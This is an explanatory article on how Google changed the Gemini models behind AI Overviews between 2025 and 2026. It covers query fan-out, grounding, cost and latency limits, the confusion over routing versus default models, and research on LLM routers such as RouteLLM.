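# How Google moved AI Overviews from routing hard questions to Gemini 3 to using Gemini 3 by default

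## What are AI Overviews, and how does a Gemini model produce one?

AI Overviews are summaries that Google generates and places above the ordinary results for some searches, with links to supporting web pages. Google writes them with a large language model, a program that has learned from a large amount of text to produce more of it, piece by piece. Google's large language models are called Gemini, and the company replaces them often. In November 2025 it announced that the hardest questions in Search would go to a new model, Gemini 3, and in January 2026 it made Gemini 3 the default for AI Overviews worldwide. The effect on the summaries' accuracy, speed and cost is harder to establish than Google's announcements suggest, partly because of how Google puts a summary together.

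The feature began in May 2023 as Search Generative Experience, an experiment that users had to switch on. Google renamed it and launched it to users in the United States in May 2024 (Rijo, 2026, *Explaining AI Overviews*). Within days people were sharing its bad answers. The best known, which came from an old forum post, suggested using glue to keep the cheese on a pizza. Google kept expanding the feature, and says overviews now run in more than 200 markets. The company's latest user figure, from May 2026, is over 2.5 billion people a month, as reported in PC Gamer's *AI Mode has been a revelation, our biggest upgrade to Search ever*. Users don't have to ask for an overview, so that number presumably includes many people who saw one and scrolled past.

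### One search, step by step

Google's guide for website owners uses the example of someone who searches for "how to fix a lawn that's full of weeds". Ordinary search would return a ranked list of pages. Showing a summary above that list requires several more steps.

Google first decides whether to show a summary. According to its paper *AI Overviews and the AI Mode experiment in Search* (2025), the summary should add something to what Search already offers, and Google's systems should have high confidence in its quality. The typical case is a question that calls for several sources, such as the lawn question. Google tries to keep overviews off searches about highly sensitive, explicit or dangerous topics, and it may withhold them for breaking news, where an answer can go out of date in minutes. It also tries to withhold them when the web has little good material on a subject, which the company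 calls a data void. According to Rijo, Elizabeth Reid, who ran Google Search when the feature launched, said data voids were one cause of the bad answers in May 2024.

Google has not said at what point this check runs. Its systems could decide from the question alone, or they could generate a draft first and discard it if it looks poor, which would add to Google's computing costs.

It is unclear how often overviews appear. Google says only that they "often don't trigger", in its documentation for site owners, *AI features and your website*. Outside estimates come mainly from companies that sell search-marketing software. Semrush found overviews on 13.14% of search results, according to Rijo, who gives no date or sample size but adds that the rate has since risen unevenly across industries. BrightEdge put the share at about half of queries, after growth of 52% in a year. That estimate deserves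 less weight because it appears in background notes that Search Engine Journal's newsroom software drafted for a podcast transcript in 2026. The notes also give no sample size.

Growth probably accounts for only part of the gap. If BrightEdge's numbers are right, overviews appeared on roughly a third of its queries a year earlier, which is still two and a half times Semrush's rate. The choice of queries matters a great deal, because a sample full of long "how do I" questions will trigger far more overviews than one full of website names. Neither figure is a good guide to the share of all Google searches that get a summary.

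If the lawn question qualifies, a model may then generate several related searches from it. Google runs these at the same time and combines the results, a technique it calls query fan-out. For the lawn, Google suggests searches for the best herbicides, ways to remove weeds without chemicals, and how to keep them from coming back. Because the searches run in parallel, the wait is about as long as the slowest one. Nikola Todorovic, an engineering director at Google Search, described an overview on the company's podcast as a normal search with "perhaps a few fan outs", according to the transcript at Search Engine Journal. Google's documentation states that overviews "may" use the technique, so some presumably use only the query the user typed.

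Fan-out lets the model influence the answer before it starts writing, since a model that interprets the question better will search for different pages. Google advertises this as a benefit of each upgrade. Reid (2025) wrote in *Google Search with Gemini 3* that the new model would let Search run even more searches and find content it had previously missed, but gave no figure for either. A year later, the company made much the same claim for a newer model, Gemini 4 Hydrogen, as Newsroom America reported in *Google Brings Gemini 4 Hydrogen to Search Worldwide* (2026). So when the summaries get better or worse after Google changes the model, the cause may be the pages the model found rather than how it wrote the summary.

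The searches go to Google's index, its stored record of the web, and Google's ranking systems order the results. The overview uses the same retrieval and ranking as the ordinary list of results, a layer Todorovic called "old school." The system then gives the model pages fetched for the question, and the model writes from them instead of relying only on what it retained from training. Engineers call this method retrieval-augmented generation, or grounding. In the strict sense, an answer is grounded only if the linked sources support its claims.

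It is not certain how much of its existing search system Google uses at this step. In September 2025 a US court, ruling on remedies in the government's monopoly case against Google, wrote that the company grounds its Gemini models with a technology called FastSearch. *Google FastSearch Is Faster Than Google Search*, from Search Engine Roundtable, explained that FastSearch is quicker than normal Search because it retrieves fewer documents, and that the quality of its results can be lower. A writer at Search Engine Journal took the ruling to cover AI Overviews, but the court discussed Gemini models in general without naming the feature, and Todorovic's later account suggests otherwise. Both could be right if, for example, Google uses its full ranking system for the typed query and FastSearch for the extra ones, though that is a guess. The ruling does establish that Google will accept somewhat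 worse search results to save time when grounding its models.

The model then writes the overview, drawing on the titles of the results, the snippets (the few lines of text under each title) and further context from the pages themselves, according to Todorovic. Google uses a version of Gemini customised for the job, which it says works with its quality and ranking systems and with the Knowledge Graph, a database of facts about people, places and things. Google has said little publicly about how it customises the model. For AI Mode, its conversational search product, it has described training that rewards the model for statements that are likely to be accurate and that its inputs support. The model for AI Overviews may well be trained in a similar way, since Google announced a custom Gemini 2.5 for both products in May 2025, as Aleyda Solis noted in *Google AI Mode's Query Fan-Out Technique*.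 Test scores for the Gemini models that Google sells to developers may therefore not apply exactly to the closely related model in Search.

The links are added at or near the end of the process. Google says its models identify more supporting pages while the response is still being generated, so the links beside an overview can be more varied than those in a classic search. To be eligible, a page only has to be indexed by Google and able to appear with a snippet. Since July 2026, owners can also withdraw a whole site from these features with a setting in Search Console, Google's dashboard for site owners.

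Google argues that all this makes overviews less likely than other products built on language models to hallucinate, or confidently invent facts. But it acknowledges that an overview can misinterpret a page or miss its context. A link shows readers where to check a claim, but it doesn't guarantee that the page supports it.

### AI Mode and the Gemini app

Two other Google products answer questions with Gemini models, and reports about one often get attached to another.

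AI Mode is a separate conversational interface within Google Search. Users go there expecting a generated answer and can ask follow-up questions, with their earlier questions kept as context. It began in March 2025 as an experiment for paying subscribers and opened to everyone in the United States that May. Like AI Overviews, it uses fan-out and links to its sources, but it answers a far wider range of questions. Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, said in October 2026 that AI Mode queries are about three times as long as traditional searches, as Kanchwala reported in *Google's AI Push Is Lifting Search*.

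The Gemini app is Google's general chatbot, its counterpart to ChatGPT. It is separate from Search, though it shares its name with the Gemini models. By Google's figures, AI Mode had passed 1 billion monthly users by the middle of 2026, and the app reached the same mark in October (Rijo, 2026, *Gemini app gains 350m users in a year to pass 1bn*).

AI Overviews and AI Mode have become less distinct. When Google changed the model in January 2026, it also let users ask a follow-up question directly from an overview and continue in AI Mode. Google's *Just ask anything* presented this as a quick snapshot first and a deeper conversation for those who want it. By July, Pichai (2026) was describing the two in *Q2 2026 earnings call* as one seamless experience. But Google's documentation allows for each to use different models and techniques, so an announcement about AI Mode doesn't establish which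 model writes the overviews.

### Time and cost on the results page

A language model reads and writes in tokens, units of text that are often part of a word. It produces them one after another, so a longer answer takes longer, and developers who rent a model pay by the token. Many recent models also generate thinking tokens, text in which they work through a problem before starting the visible answer. This tends to help with hard questions but adds time and cost. A model that produces 200 tokens a second can finish a 150-token summary in under a second, but if it first generates 1,000 thinking tokens, the reader waits five seconds before the summary begins.

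Chatbot users will often put up with a delay because they asked for a generated answer and have nothing else on the screen to look at. People searching Google may not have wanted one, and the ordinary results are already there underneath. If a summary takes five seconds to appear, many of them will already have clicked on something else.

Cost is also a tighter constraint, because Google pays to generate an overview whether or not anyone reads it, and the product has billions of users. An extra tenth of a cent per summary adds a million dollars for every billion summaries. Computing capacity is short as well. Pichai told investors in July 2026 that Google was still "supply constrained" in meeting demand for its models, so Google cannot rent out chips that it is using for free summaries. On the same call, he said the cost of AI Mode responses had fallen to its lowest level since launch, but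 he did not give a figure or mention the cost of an overview.

Google handles these limits by building models of different sizes. In the Gemini 3 family, Pro is the larger and more capable model. Flash is meant to keep most of Pro's reasoning ability while being fast and cheap enough for a mass product. Google released Pro in November 2025 and Flash, which it described as "built for speed", a month later. It made Flash the default in AI Mode at launch, with the Pro models available as a separate choice to some users. Because "Gemini 3" names the whole family, a statement that Gemini 3 writes the overviews could refer to either model.

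A system can use both a default model and a router. A default model answers unless a rule or the user selects another. A router looks at each question and chooses which model will answer it, so that Google can keep the expensive model for questions that need it. In November 2025, Reid announced that Google would route the most challenging questions to Gemini 3 Pro, which she called the frontier model, meaning the most capable one the company then offered. Faster models would keep handling simpler tasks.

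On 12 November 2026, Google made Gemini 4 Hydrogen the default in AI Mode and began using it for the hardest AI Overview questions (Southern, 2026, *Google Makes Gemini 4 Hydrogen The Default Model In AI Mode*). Google now calls a larger model, Gemini 4 Carbon, its frontier model in Search. If Hydrogen handles only the hardest overview questions, some other model still writes the rest.

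## When did Gemini 3 start writing AI Overviews?

Gemini 3 began writing some AI Overviews on 16 January 2026, when Google started sending it the hardest questions from paying subscribers who search in English. On 27 January, Google made it the default for everyone. Google had brought Gemini 3 into Search in November 2025, which one account gives as the start, but those releases were for AI Mode, and Google said then that overviews would use the model soon.

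| Date | What Google released | Who got it |
|---|---|---|
| 18 November 2025 | Gemini 3 Pro as a choice in AI Mode | US subscribers to Google AI Pro and Ultra, the company's paid AI plans |
| 26 November 2025 | Automatic routing of hard questions to Gemini 3 Pro in AI Mode | Probably the same US subscribers |
| December 2025 | Gemini 3 Flash as the default in AI Mode | Everyone, worldwide |
| 16 January 2026 | Automatic routing of hard questions to Gemini 3 Pro in AI Overviews | AI Pro and Ultra subscribers worldwide, in English |
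| 27 January 2026 | Gemini 3 as the default for AI Overviews | Everyone, worldwide |

### The models before Gemini 3

Google had already changed the model behind AI Overviews at least twice in 2025. In March, it announced in *Expanding AI Overviews and introducing AI Mode* that it had brought in Gemini 2.0 for users in the United States to help with harder questions, starting with coding, advanced mathematics and multimodal queries. Multimodal queries can include something other than text, such as a photo. Google didn't name the model that kept answering the easier questions.

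In May 2025, Google brought a customised Gemini 2.5 to both AI Overviews and AI Mode. This time Google didn't limit the new model to hard questions, though the rollout described in *AI in Search* was still only for the US. So the customised Gemini 2.5 probably wrote the overviews that people in the US saw in October 2025.

We have much less evidence for other countries. Search Engine Land's *Google Search to route complex queries to Gemini 3* reports that Jonathon Heard, Google's industry head for insurance, told a London audience in November 2025 that AI Mode there ran on Gemini 2.5 "at the minute". If he was right, Google was using the model outside the US by then, and it would be a little odd for British AI Overviews to use an older one. But the two products can use different models, Heard doesn't work on Search, and Google corrected other things he said at the same event.

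The New York Times had an AI start-up, Oumi, test AI Overviews in October 2025 and again in February 2026. The Times reported that in October the most complex questions went to "Gemini 2", according to the extract in beSpacific's *How Accurate Are Google’s A.I. Overviews?* That name could mean either Gemini 2.0 or Gemini 2.5. Search Engine Land's *Google AI Overviews* also uses it, but only in summarizing the Times article, so it isn't separate evidence. Gemini 2.5 fits Google's own announcements better, at least if Oumi ran its searches from the US.

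The Times's wording also suggests that another model may have handled the simpler questions in October. When Reid announced the Gemini 3 router in November, she wrote that Google was "enhancing" its automatic model selection and "continuing" to use faster models for simpler tasks. That implies Search was already choosing between models, although she may have meant only AI Mode. Gemini 3 may therefore have replaced several models in AI Overviews, but Google has never published a list of them.

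### From the launch to the default

When Google released Gemini 3 on 18 November, it put the model into Search the same day, which it had not done with any earlier Gemini. Goldman (2025) reported in *Google releases its heavily hyped Gemini 3 AI in a sweeping rollout* that Robby Stein, a vice president of product for Google Search, emphasized this at the press preview. The Search release was limited to US subscribers, who had to open AI Mode and pick "Thinking" from a menu of models. Google did not change the summaries on the ordinary results page, which then had 2 billion users a month.

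Reid promised that Google would start routing hard questions in AI Mode and AI Overviews to Gemini 3 "in the coming weeks", again only for US subscribers. Stein made the same promise on X.

Google told Search Engine Land that the router would change which model answered a query and keep the user on the same page. This corrected Google's own Heard, who had told his London audience that Google would move people with very long and complex queries from ordinary search to AI Mode, where Gemini 3 could build them an interactive answer. Under that plan, Gemini 3 would not have needed to write overviews for those questions.

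On 26 November, Nick Fox, a senior vice president at Google, wrote on X that the company had "just shipped" automatic routing to Gemini 3 Pro in AI Mode. Search Engine Roundtable's *Gemini 3 Now Powering Google AI Mode For Some Queries, Automatically* (2025) reconciled this with a launch in Search "on day one" by concluding that subscribers had been able to choose Gemini 3 since 18 November, and that Google would now also select it automatically.

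In December, Google made Gemini 3 Flash the default model in AI Mode worldwide and let everyone in the US choose Gemini 3 Pro there, with higher usage limits for subscribers. It announced no changes to AI Overviews, so the gap between the two products widened. For several weeks, a person without a subscription could get a Gemini 3 answer in AI Mode but an older model's summary above the ordinary search results for the same question.

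In May 2025, Google had said it would bring its most advanced capabilities to AI Mode first and then move many of them into the main search page, and Gemini 3 roughly followed that order. Earlier releases hadn't always done so, since the custom Gemini 2.5 went to both products in the same week. Google has not explained why it took ten weeks to make Gemini 3 the default for AI Overviews. The tighter limits on time and cost on the results page are an obvious possible reason, but this is a guess.

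Subscribers got Gemini 3 in AI Overviews first. Late on Friday 16 January, Stein wrote on X that AI Overviews "now tap into Gemini 3 Pro for complex topics". This was more than eight weeks after Google had promised the change in the "coming weeks". The release was broader than promised, covering AI Pro and Ultra subscribers worldwide who searched in English. The older system still handled subscribers' easy questions and all questions from everyone else.

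Google announced Gemini 3 as the new default model for AI Overviews on 27 January, together with the link from an overview into AI Mode. Li (2026) reported in *Google AI Overviews get Gemini 3 upgrade, seamless AI Mode transfer* that the change applied worldwide. Google did not limit it by subscription or language. It called the model "Gemini 3" without specifying Pro or Flash.

The change may not have reached everyone that day. Southern noted that availability could vary by market, and Search Engine Roundtable's *Gemini 3 Powering Google AI Overviews Globally* (2026) described the default as covering "most" overviews. On 4 February, Pichai spoke of the change as finished, telling investors that "last week, we upgraded AI Overviews to Gemini 3", according to the transcript of Alphabet's *2025 Q4 Earnings Call* (2026). His dates need some care, though, because on the same call he dated the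 launch of Gemini 3 to December, when only Flash came out. The older system could still have written an overview on 28 January, but very probably not one in mid-February.

### Did routing in AI Overviews begin in November?

On 27 January, reporters gave conflicting accounts of Google's earlier use of Gemini 3 in AI Overviews, and probably neither account was right. According to Engadget's *Gemini 3 is now Google's default model for AI Overviews*, Google had first deployed Gemini 3 in overviews in November, through a router that sent it the most difficult questions. Southern, writing about the same announcement, still described the router as something Google had said it planned to add.

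Engadget's article on the Gemini 3 launch, *Google's new Gemini 3 model arrives in AI Mode*, correctly described the router as a plan for both products. Two months later, Engadget seems to have assumed that Google had carried out the plan on schedule. It cited no announcement that routing had gone live in overviews.

When Fox first posted on 26 November, he named both AI Overviews and AI Mode. About 30 minutes later he edited the post to mention only AI Mode. Search Engine Roundtable reproduced both versions. He probably would not have removed the reference if Gemini 3 had already been writing AI Overviews.

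Later coverage muddled this edit. In January, Search Engine Roundtable's *Google AI Overviews Powered By Gemini 3 Pro For Complex Queries* (2026) reported that Google had announced the feature for overviews in November but then "edited its story" to cover AI Mode alone. Although "story" suggests Reid's blog post, the article was more likely referring to Fox's post on X. Copies of Reid's post from June and September 2026 still include both products, in the same words that Search Engine Roundtable quoted when the post came out and again on 28 November, two days after Fox's edit. Google would have had to delete the mention of AI Overviews after that and restore it by June, which is possible but far-fetched.

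The unedited blog post doesn't favour Engadget's account. Reid was describing what Google intended to do in the following weeks, and Google could have left the post unchanged even if it missed that schedule.

Stein's post of 16 January is the best evidence for the later date. He called the change an update and wrote that Google would route hard questions in overviews "just like we do in AI Mode", which fits a feature that AI Mode already had and overviews were just getting. The Decoder's *Google upgrades AI Overviews with Gemini 3 Pro for complex queries* and Schwartz's *Some Google AI Overviews now use Gemini 3 Pro* give the same sequence. Neither adds much independent support, since The Decoder's source was Stein's post and Schwartz also runs Search Engine Roundtable. The January date therefore depends on posts on X by two Google executives. Fox withdrew the claim about overviews in November,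 and Stein made it in January. Both were in a position to know, and Google had no obvious reason to announce a finished feature seven weeks late.

Google could still have tested Gemini 3 in a small number of overviews earlier. It did this with the follow-up link, which it had been testing since December, according to Li, before releasing it in January. A test of Gemini 3 might explain Fox's slip, but there is no direct evidence of one, and a test on a few users would not make Engadget's account correct.

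The choice of date makes a large difference to how many overviews Gemini 3 could have written before it became the default. On Engadget's account, it had the hard questions for about two months. If routing began in January, that period lasted eleven days and involved only subscribers, presumably only while they were signed in. (Google may have kept routing some questions after 27 January, but by then Gemini 3 was also the default.)

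It is unclear how many people subscribed to AI Pro or Ultra at the time, but Google's figures give an upper limit. Pichai said Google had over 325 million paid subscriptions across its consumer services, including YouTube Premium. AI Overviews had about 2 billion monthly users in November. Even if every subscription was for an AI plan and belonged to a different person, routing could have reached only about one in six overview users, and only for hard questions in English. The real share was surely far smaller. Almost everyone went straight from the older system to Gemini 3 as the default, so overviews from December and early January work as well as those from October as a "before" sample.

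## Does "default" mean that one model answers every question?

"Default" probably doesn't mean that one model answers every question. When Google made Gemini 3 the default for AI Overviews on 27 January 2026, it named only the model family. The most detailed account from that day suggests that Gemini 3 Flash, the faster and cheaper model, wrote most of the summaries. Harder questions got more thinking or, for paying subscribers, Gemini 3 Pro. Google has since changed the models in Search several times. It now sends the hardest overview questions to Gemini 4 Hydrogen and has not said which model writes the rest.

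### Which Gemini 3?

Stein wrote that Google was "making Gemini 3 the new default model for AI Overviews globally" (quoted in PPC Land, 2026) and promised a "best-in-class AI response" on the results page. Neither phrase specifies which Gemini 3 model. Li put "Gemini 3" in quotation marks when reporting the change, and noted that AI Mode had received both Flash and Pro at the end of 2025.

PPC Land wrote that Google was bringing its "most advanced reasoning model" to overviews, which in January would have meant Gemini 3 Pro. That description was the outlet's own, and the sentence it quoted from Stein doesn't support it.

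Google had been more specific in the weeks before. In December it named Gemini 3 Flash as the new default in AI Mode, and on 16 January Stein named Gemini 3 Pro as the model for subscribers' hard questions in overviews. Eleven days later he wrote only "Gemini 3". If Pro had been about to write summaries for some two billion people, Google would have had good reason to advertise it. The family name also suits a system that uses more than one Gemini 3 model. This is fairly weak evidence, though, because Google also didn't name a variant in May 2025, when it announced "a custom version of Gemini 2.5" for AI Overviews and AI Mode.

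Ryan Whitwam reported in Ars Technica on 27 January that, according to Google, AI Overviews picks the right model for each question. A simple question may go to Gemini 3 Flash with little reasoning, while a complex one may get more reasoning or, if the person subscribes, Gemini 3 Pro.

The general claim in that account comes from Google, and it is hard to reconcile with a single model that treats every question alike. The examples are more tentative because they are worded with "may", and Google has not published a description of its system that would show how it handled any given case. Still, no other report from that day explains how a "default" could work alongside a choice of models, and the account also fits what Google had already built in AI Mode.

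### What Gemini 3 Flash made possible

In November 2025, Gemini 3 Pro was the only Gemini 3 model that Google had released. Making "Gemini 3" the default for overviews then would have meant sending every question to the company's largest and most expensive model, including questions that an older model could answer well. Reid instead announced that the hardest questions would go to Pro, while "faster models" would keep handling the simpler ones. Those faster models had to come from an earlier generation, unless Google was using an unreleased one.

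Google released Gemini 3 Flash in December and made it AI Mode's default worldwide the same day. Google said the model offered the reasoning of Gemini 3 "at the speed you expect of Search". It also said Flash was good at handling images as well as text, and at tool use (calling on other software, such as a search engine, while it works). Tool use matters in AI Mode because the product has to search the web before it writes an answer. Google's post included no test results for Flash inside Search to support these claims.

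With Flash available, Google could use Gemini 3 for every question by replacing the older, faster models with Flash and keeping Pro for the hard questions. To outsiders this would look like a switch to one model, because both are called Gemini 3, but the system would still route each question to either a small model or a large one.

By 27 January, Flash had been answering AI Mode questions around the world for more than a month, so Google knew how it behaved with real searches. The results page has tighter limits on time and cost, but Flash was an obvious candidate for AI Overviews because it already worked as the default in AI Mode.

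Pro had a narrower role in AI Mode, where people had to pick it from a menu. Much of what Google advertised for Pro, such as interactive simulations and page layouts the model builds for one question, would be of little use in a short summary.

AI Mode's usage limits on Pro are good evidence that Pro did not become the default for AI Overviews. In December, Google limited how much people could use Pro even when they had opened AI Mode and selected the model themselves. The company is unlikely to have started running the same model six weeks later, without any limit, for everyone whose search triggered an overview.

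### Did Google remove the router?

Engadget reported that Google was making Gemini 3 "the standard for all users globally". It didn't say that Google had removed the router, but a reader could easily infer that, because a router seems unnecessary if every question goes to Gemini 3.

According to Whitwam, Google still chose a model for each question and changed only which models it chose from. The table compares his account with the two ways Google could have dropped the router. Its entries for the days before the change apply to a subscriber searching in English.

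| | Easy question | Hard question, no subscription | Hard question, subscriber |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 to 26 January | Older system | Older system | Gemini 3 Pro |
| From 27 January, if Google kept selecting | Flash, little thinking | Flash, more thinking | Flash with more thinking, or Pro |
| From 27 January, if Flash answered everything | Flash | Flash | Flash |
| From 27 January, if Pro answered everything | Pro | Pro | Pro |

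It seems implausible that Google dropped the router and had either Flash or Pro answer every question. Using only Flash would have taken Pro away from paying customers eleven days after they got it, and Google would have done so in an announcement about an upgrade. Using only Pro would have meant offering free access to a model that Google was still rationing in AI Mode, at a time when computing capacity was short.

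In Google's usage, a product could have a default model and still route some questions to another model. Flash had been the default in AI Mode since December, yet Stein's post of 16 January described routing hard questions in AI Mode in the present tense. The default model answered the questions that weren't routed elsewhere.

In AI Mode, "default" also distinguishes a model from the others on the menu. AI Overviews have no such menu, so Stein may have borrowed the word and meant only that Gemini 3 was now the standard model. He didn't mention a router in his sentence about the default, but he also didn't announce there that Google was ending the routing feature it had released less than two weeks earlier. It would have been strange to end the feature so soon without explaining why.

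Later evidence also makes it likely that Google kept its router after January. In November 2026, Google began using Gemini 4 Hydrogen for the hardest questions in AI Overviews, as Southern reported, which requires some way of telling hard questions from the others. Google could have removed the router in January and built another by November, but that is less likely because it had been treating harder overview questions differently since March 2025, when it brought in Gemini 2.0 for them.

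So Google very likely kept selecting between models, or at least between levels of effort. For most people, it may have varied only the effort. According to Whitwam, only subscribers could get Pro, so everyone else's questions may all have gone to Flash, which then did more or less thinking depending on the question. If so, one model did answer everything for those users, but a hard question would still have taken longer and cost Google more, much as if it had gone to a larger model.

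At most about one in six overview users subscribed to AI Pro or Ultra, and only their hard questions would have gone to Gemini 3 Pro. If subscribers search about as often as other people, Gemini 3 Flash must have written well over five in six overviews, and probably nearly all of them. For most purposes, then, "Gemini 3 in AI Overviews" meant Flash, in whatever customised form Google used, so test scores for Pro are a poor guide to the summaries most people saw.

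### The models that came later

Google announced at least five more model changes in Search between May and early December 2026. Only the Hydrogen release is known to have affected AI Overviews.

| Date in 2026 | Model | Use in Search |
|---|---|---|
| May | Gemini 3.5 Flash | Default in AI Mode worldwide |
| September | Gemini 3.8 Flash | Choice in AI Mode's model menu |
| 10 November | Gemini 4 Carbon | Choice in AI Mode for AI Ultra subscribers |
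| 12 November | Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Default in AI Mode for everyone, and the hardest questions in AI Overviews |
| 3 December | Gemini 4 Neon | Choice in AI Mode for AI Pro and Ultra subscribers |

Headlines about these releases can mislead, because Google and the trade press often write "Search" when they mean AI Mode. Google's *A new era for AI Search*, published during the I/O developer conference in May, described the change as "upgrading Search with Gemini 3.5 Flash". Search Engine Roundtable's *Google Search Now Powered By Gemini 3.5 Flash With New Agentic Features* (2026) has an equally broad title, but the article says that the model powers AI Mode. Someone who saw only the title might reasonably conclude that Gemini 3.5 Flash also generates the summaries on the ordinary results page. That may be true, but Google's announcement doesn't establish it.

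The September change was smaller. Adding Gemini 3.8 Flash to AI Mode's menu let people choose it but did not by itself make it the default. AI Mode may have kept Gemini 3.5 Flash as its default until Hydrogen arrived in November.

#### Gemini 4 Carbon

Google unveiled Gemini 4 Carbon in late October and gave it first to a select group of cybersecurity defenders. It reached Search on 10 November. Keverenge (2026) reports in *Google rolls out Gemini 4 Carbon to AI Ultra subscribers* that people have to pick it from AI Mode's model menu and that Google sets a daily limit on its use. They also need a personal Google account, must be at least 18 and must live in a supported country. AI Ultra, the subscription that includes it, starts at $100 a month in the US.

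Nothing in the announcements suggests that Carbon writes AI Overviews. In *Gemini 4 Carbon Now In Google Search AI Mode*, Schwartz (2026) quotes Stein promising better responses to people's "toughest questions in AI Mode". In the same article, Rajan Patel, also of Google, calls Carbon "our latest frontier model".

According to Google's statements, Hydrogen handles the hardest questions in AI Overviews, and Carbon is a model that some subscribers select by hand. The two are easy to confuse because Google describes them in nearly the same words. Its page about AI in Search calls Carbon the new frontier model in Search and recommends it for people's "hardest problems". Two days after Carbon's release, Stein wrote that Hydrogen was handling the "hardest questions" in AI Overviews. A person who remembers that Google planned in 2025 to route hard overview questions to its frontier model could conclude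 that Carbon now has that job.

Google alone chooses the models for overviews, so subscribers cannot select Carbon for one either. Faisal (2026) explains in *Google Brings Gemini 4 Neon to Search AI Mode* that subscribers can switch models with the "+" button in the search bar, but that Search then goes straight into AI Mode.

#### Gemini 4 Hydrogen

Hydrogen is the model that Google now uses most widely in Search. *Introducing Gemini 4 Hydrogen* (Kavukcuoglu, 2026) describes it as fast and cost-efficient, a "daily driver" for everyday tasks and for multi-step work that it carries out on its own. It has roughly the same role that Flash had in the Gemini 3 family.

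Google's announcement for Search was again broad. *Google Search gets a major upgrade with Gemini 4 Hydrogen* (Stein, 2026) describes bringing the model to Google Search globally, and Newsroom America repeated the company's description of it as the "biggest model upgrade to Search yet". Readers could easily infer from this that Hydrogen writes every AI Overview.

Stein was more precise in a statement that The Verge reported. *What Gemini 4 Hydrogen means for your Google searches* (Owen, 2026) quotes Stein as saying that Hydrogen was "the new default model in AI Mode" and was "being used for your hardest questions in AI Overviews". Stein described the two products differently in one sentence, and Southern's report makes the same distinction. If Hydrogen had become the default in both, it would have been simpler, and more impressive, to say so.

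Google had planned to send the hardest AI Overviews questions to its frontier model. A year later, in November 2026, it was sending them to a fast model and keeping its frontier models in AI Mode.

Hard questions don't necessarily get worse answers as a result. Fast models have improved a lot, and Google claims that Hydrogen scores higher than Gemini 4 Argon, another of its frontier models, on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, which combines several tests. Owen, who takes the claim from TechCrunch, adds that the result is for Hydrogen's default "high" level of thinking. The model has four levels, from low to "xhigh", and Google hasn't said which it uses in overviews. Hydrogen might do much worse at a low level.

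Google may also have made this available to more people. In January, it sent hard overview questions to Gemini 3 Pro only for subscribers. The reports of Stein's November statement mention no such restriction for Hydrogen, and a cheaper model would make the restriction easier to drop.

#### Gemini 4 Neon

The latest release, Gemini 4 Neon, came on 3 December, again for AI Mode. Schwartz (2026), in *Google AI Mode Gets Gemini 4 Neon For Subscribers*, reported that AI Pro and Ultra subscribers would see it as an option next to Hydrogen. According to Faisal, the menu presents Hydrogen as the everyday choice, Neon as the one for questions that need more analysis, and Carbon as the model for the hardest tasks. So subscribers can now choose from up to three models in AI Mode, while people reading an overview still have no choice.

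### Which model writes ordinary overviews now?

Google has not said whether one model answers every question. Its page about Search includes Hydrogen and Carbon in a list of recent improvements, but describes AI Overviews only as a quick snapshot with links, without naming a model. The last default Google is known to have announced for AI Overviews is "Gemini 3", in January.

Gemini 3 Flash could therefore still be writing the ordinary summaries. That would be surprising, because Google has replaced AI Mode's default twice since January and would be leaving its most widely seen AI product on a much older model. Google more likely moved overviews to a newer Flash model, perhaps 3.5 or 3.8, with little publicity. It could also be using a smaller model that it hasn't mentioned in connection with Search, since easy questions may not need anything better. There is no direct evidence for any of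 these possibilities.

Hydrogen is the least likely candidate, at least as of November, because Stein's wording makes little sense if Hydrogen was already answering every question. It could start doing so later. Google has twice given a new generation of Gemini the hard overview questions first and then used that generation, or the next one, more generally. The second step came about two months after the first in 2025, with Gemini 2.0 and then 2.5, and eleven days after it with Gemini 3. This time more than three weeks have passed, and the only newer release in Search has been Neon.

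This uncertainty affects how to read tests of AI Overviews. A test from February 2026 very probably measured Gemini 3, and mostly Flash. By summer, the same search could have gone to a newer model without an announcement. Tests from mid-November are also hard to interpret because, as Southern noted, Hydrogen arrived two days into a core update, which is a broad change to how Google ranks pages. An overview that improved that week may have had a better model, better pages to work from, or both.

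## How does a router choose a model, and when is one worth having?

A router usually predicts, from the question alone, whether a stronger model would give a better answer. A router is worth having when the stronger model costs much more than the cheap one and the router predicts well. In recent tests, routers have mostly predicted poorly, and a good mid-priced model can beat a router that chooses between a cheap model and an expensive one.

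Google has not published the design of its router. Researchers and other companies have described several methods, but any claim about which one Google uses is inference.

### Predicting difficulty

The simplest router is a classifier, a small model that sorts questions into categories such as "easy" and "hard". To train one, engineers run a large sample of past questions through the cheap model, grade the answers, and label each question by whether its answer was good enough. The classifier learns which features of a question tend to go with a bad answer. Before either model answers a new question, the classifier scores it, and the system sends it to the strong model if the score is above a chosen threshold.

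*Smart Model Routing for Order-of-Magnitude LLM Cost Reduction* (Elbakoury, Shah and Sharma, 2026) describes useful features for routing, including the type of task, how much material the model has to combine, and how many constraints the answer must satisfy. Some systems also have fixed rules, such as sending every medical question to the strong model whatever its score.

A classifier can look accurate and still be useless. *Unsolvability Ceiling in Multi-LLM Routing* (2026) describes routers trained on data in which one small model was the right choice for most questions. All three versions learned to pick that model almost every time, so they were "right" on 79.3% of test questions, the same score as sending every question to that model. A router in Search could easily have the same problem, since most queries are probably easy.

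### Predicting the gap between two models

A router works better if it predicts how much the stronger model would improve the answer rather than how hard the question is. If a question is so hard that both models get it wrong, Google gains nothing by paying to run the stronger one.

Elbakoury and colleagues give an example with two equally common types of question and enough money to upgrade only one. The strong model raises answer quality from 0.79 to 0.80 on the first type and from 0.81 to 1.00 on the second. A router that upgrades questions when the weak model's quality is below 0.80 chooses the first type and gains 0.01, while a router that compares how much the strong model improves each type chooses the second and gains 0.19.

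The same thing happens with real models. In *Dynamic LLM Routers are Often Misguided*, Wang, White and colleagues (2026) sorted test questions by difficulty and sent one fifth of them at a time to a stronger model. Upgrading the second-hardest fifth raised overall accuracy by 6.3 points more than upgrading the hardest fifth, where both models often failed. If Google does send its "hardest questions" to the best model, it may not be getting the most accuracy for its money. Wang and colleagues would still send the hardest questions to the stronger model, because they think users want it to attempt them even when it is likely to fail.

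*RouteLLM* (Ong, Almahairi and colleagues, 2024) was an influential early router of this kind. It learned from about 65,000 votes on Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare answers from two anonymous models. The router estimated the chance that a strong model would beat a weak one on a given question, and used the strong model whenever that chance was above a threshold.

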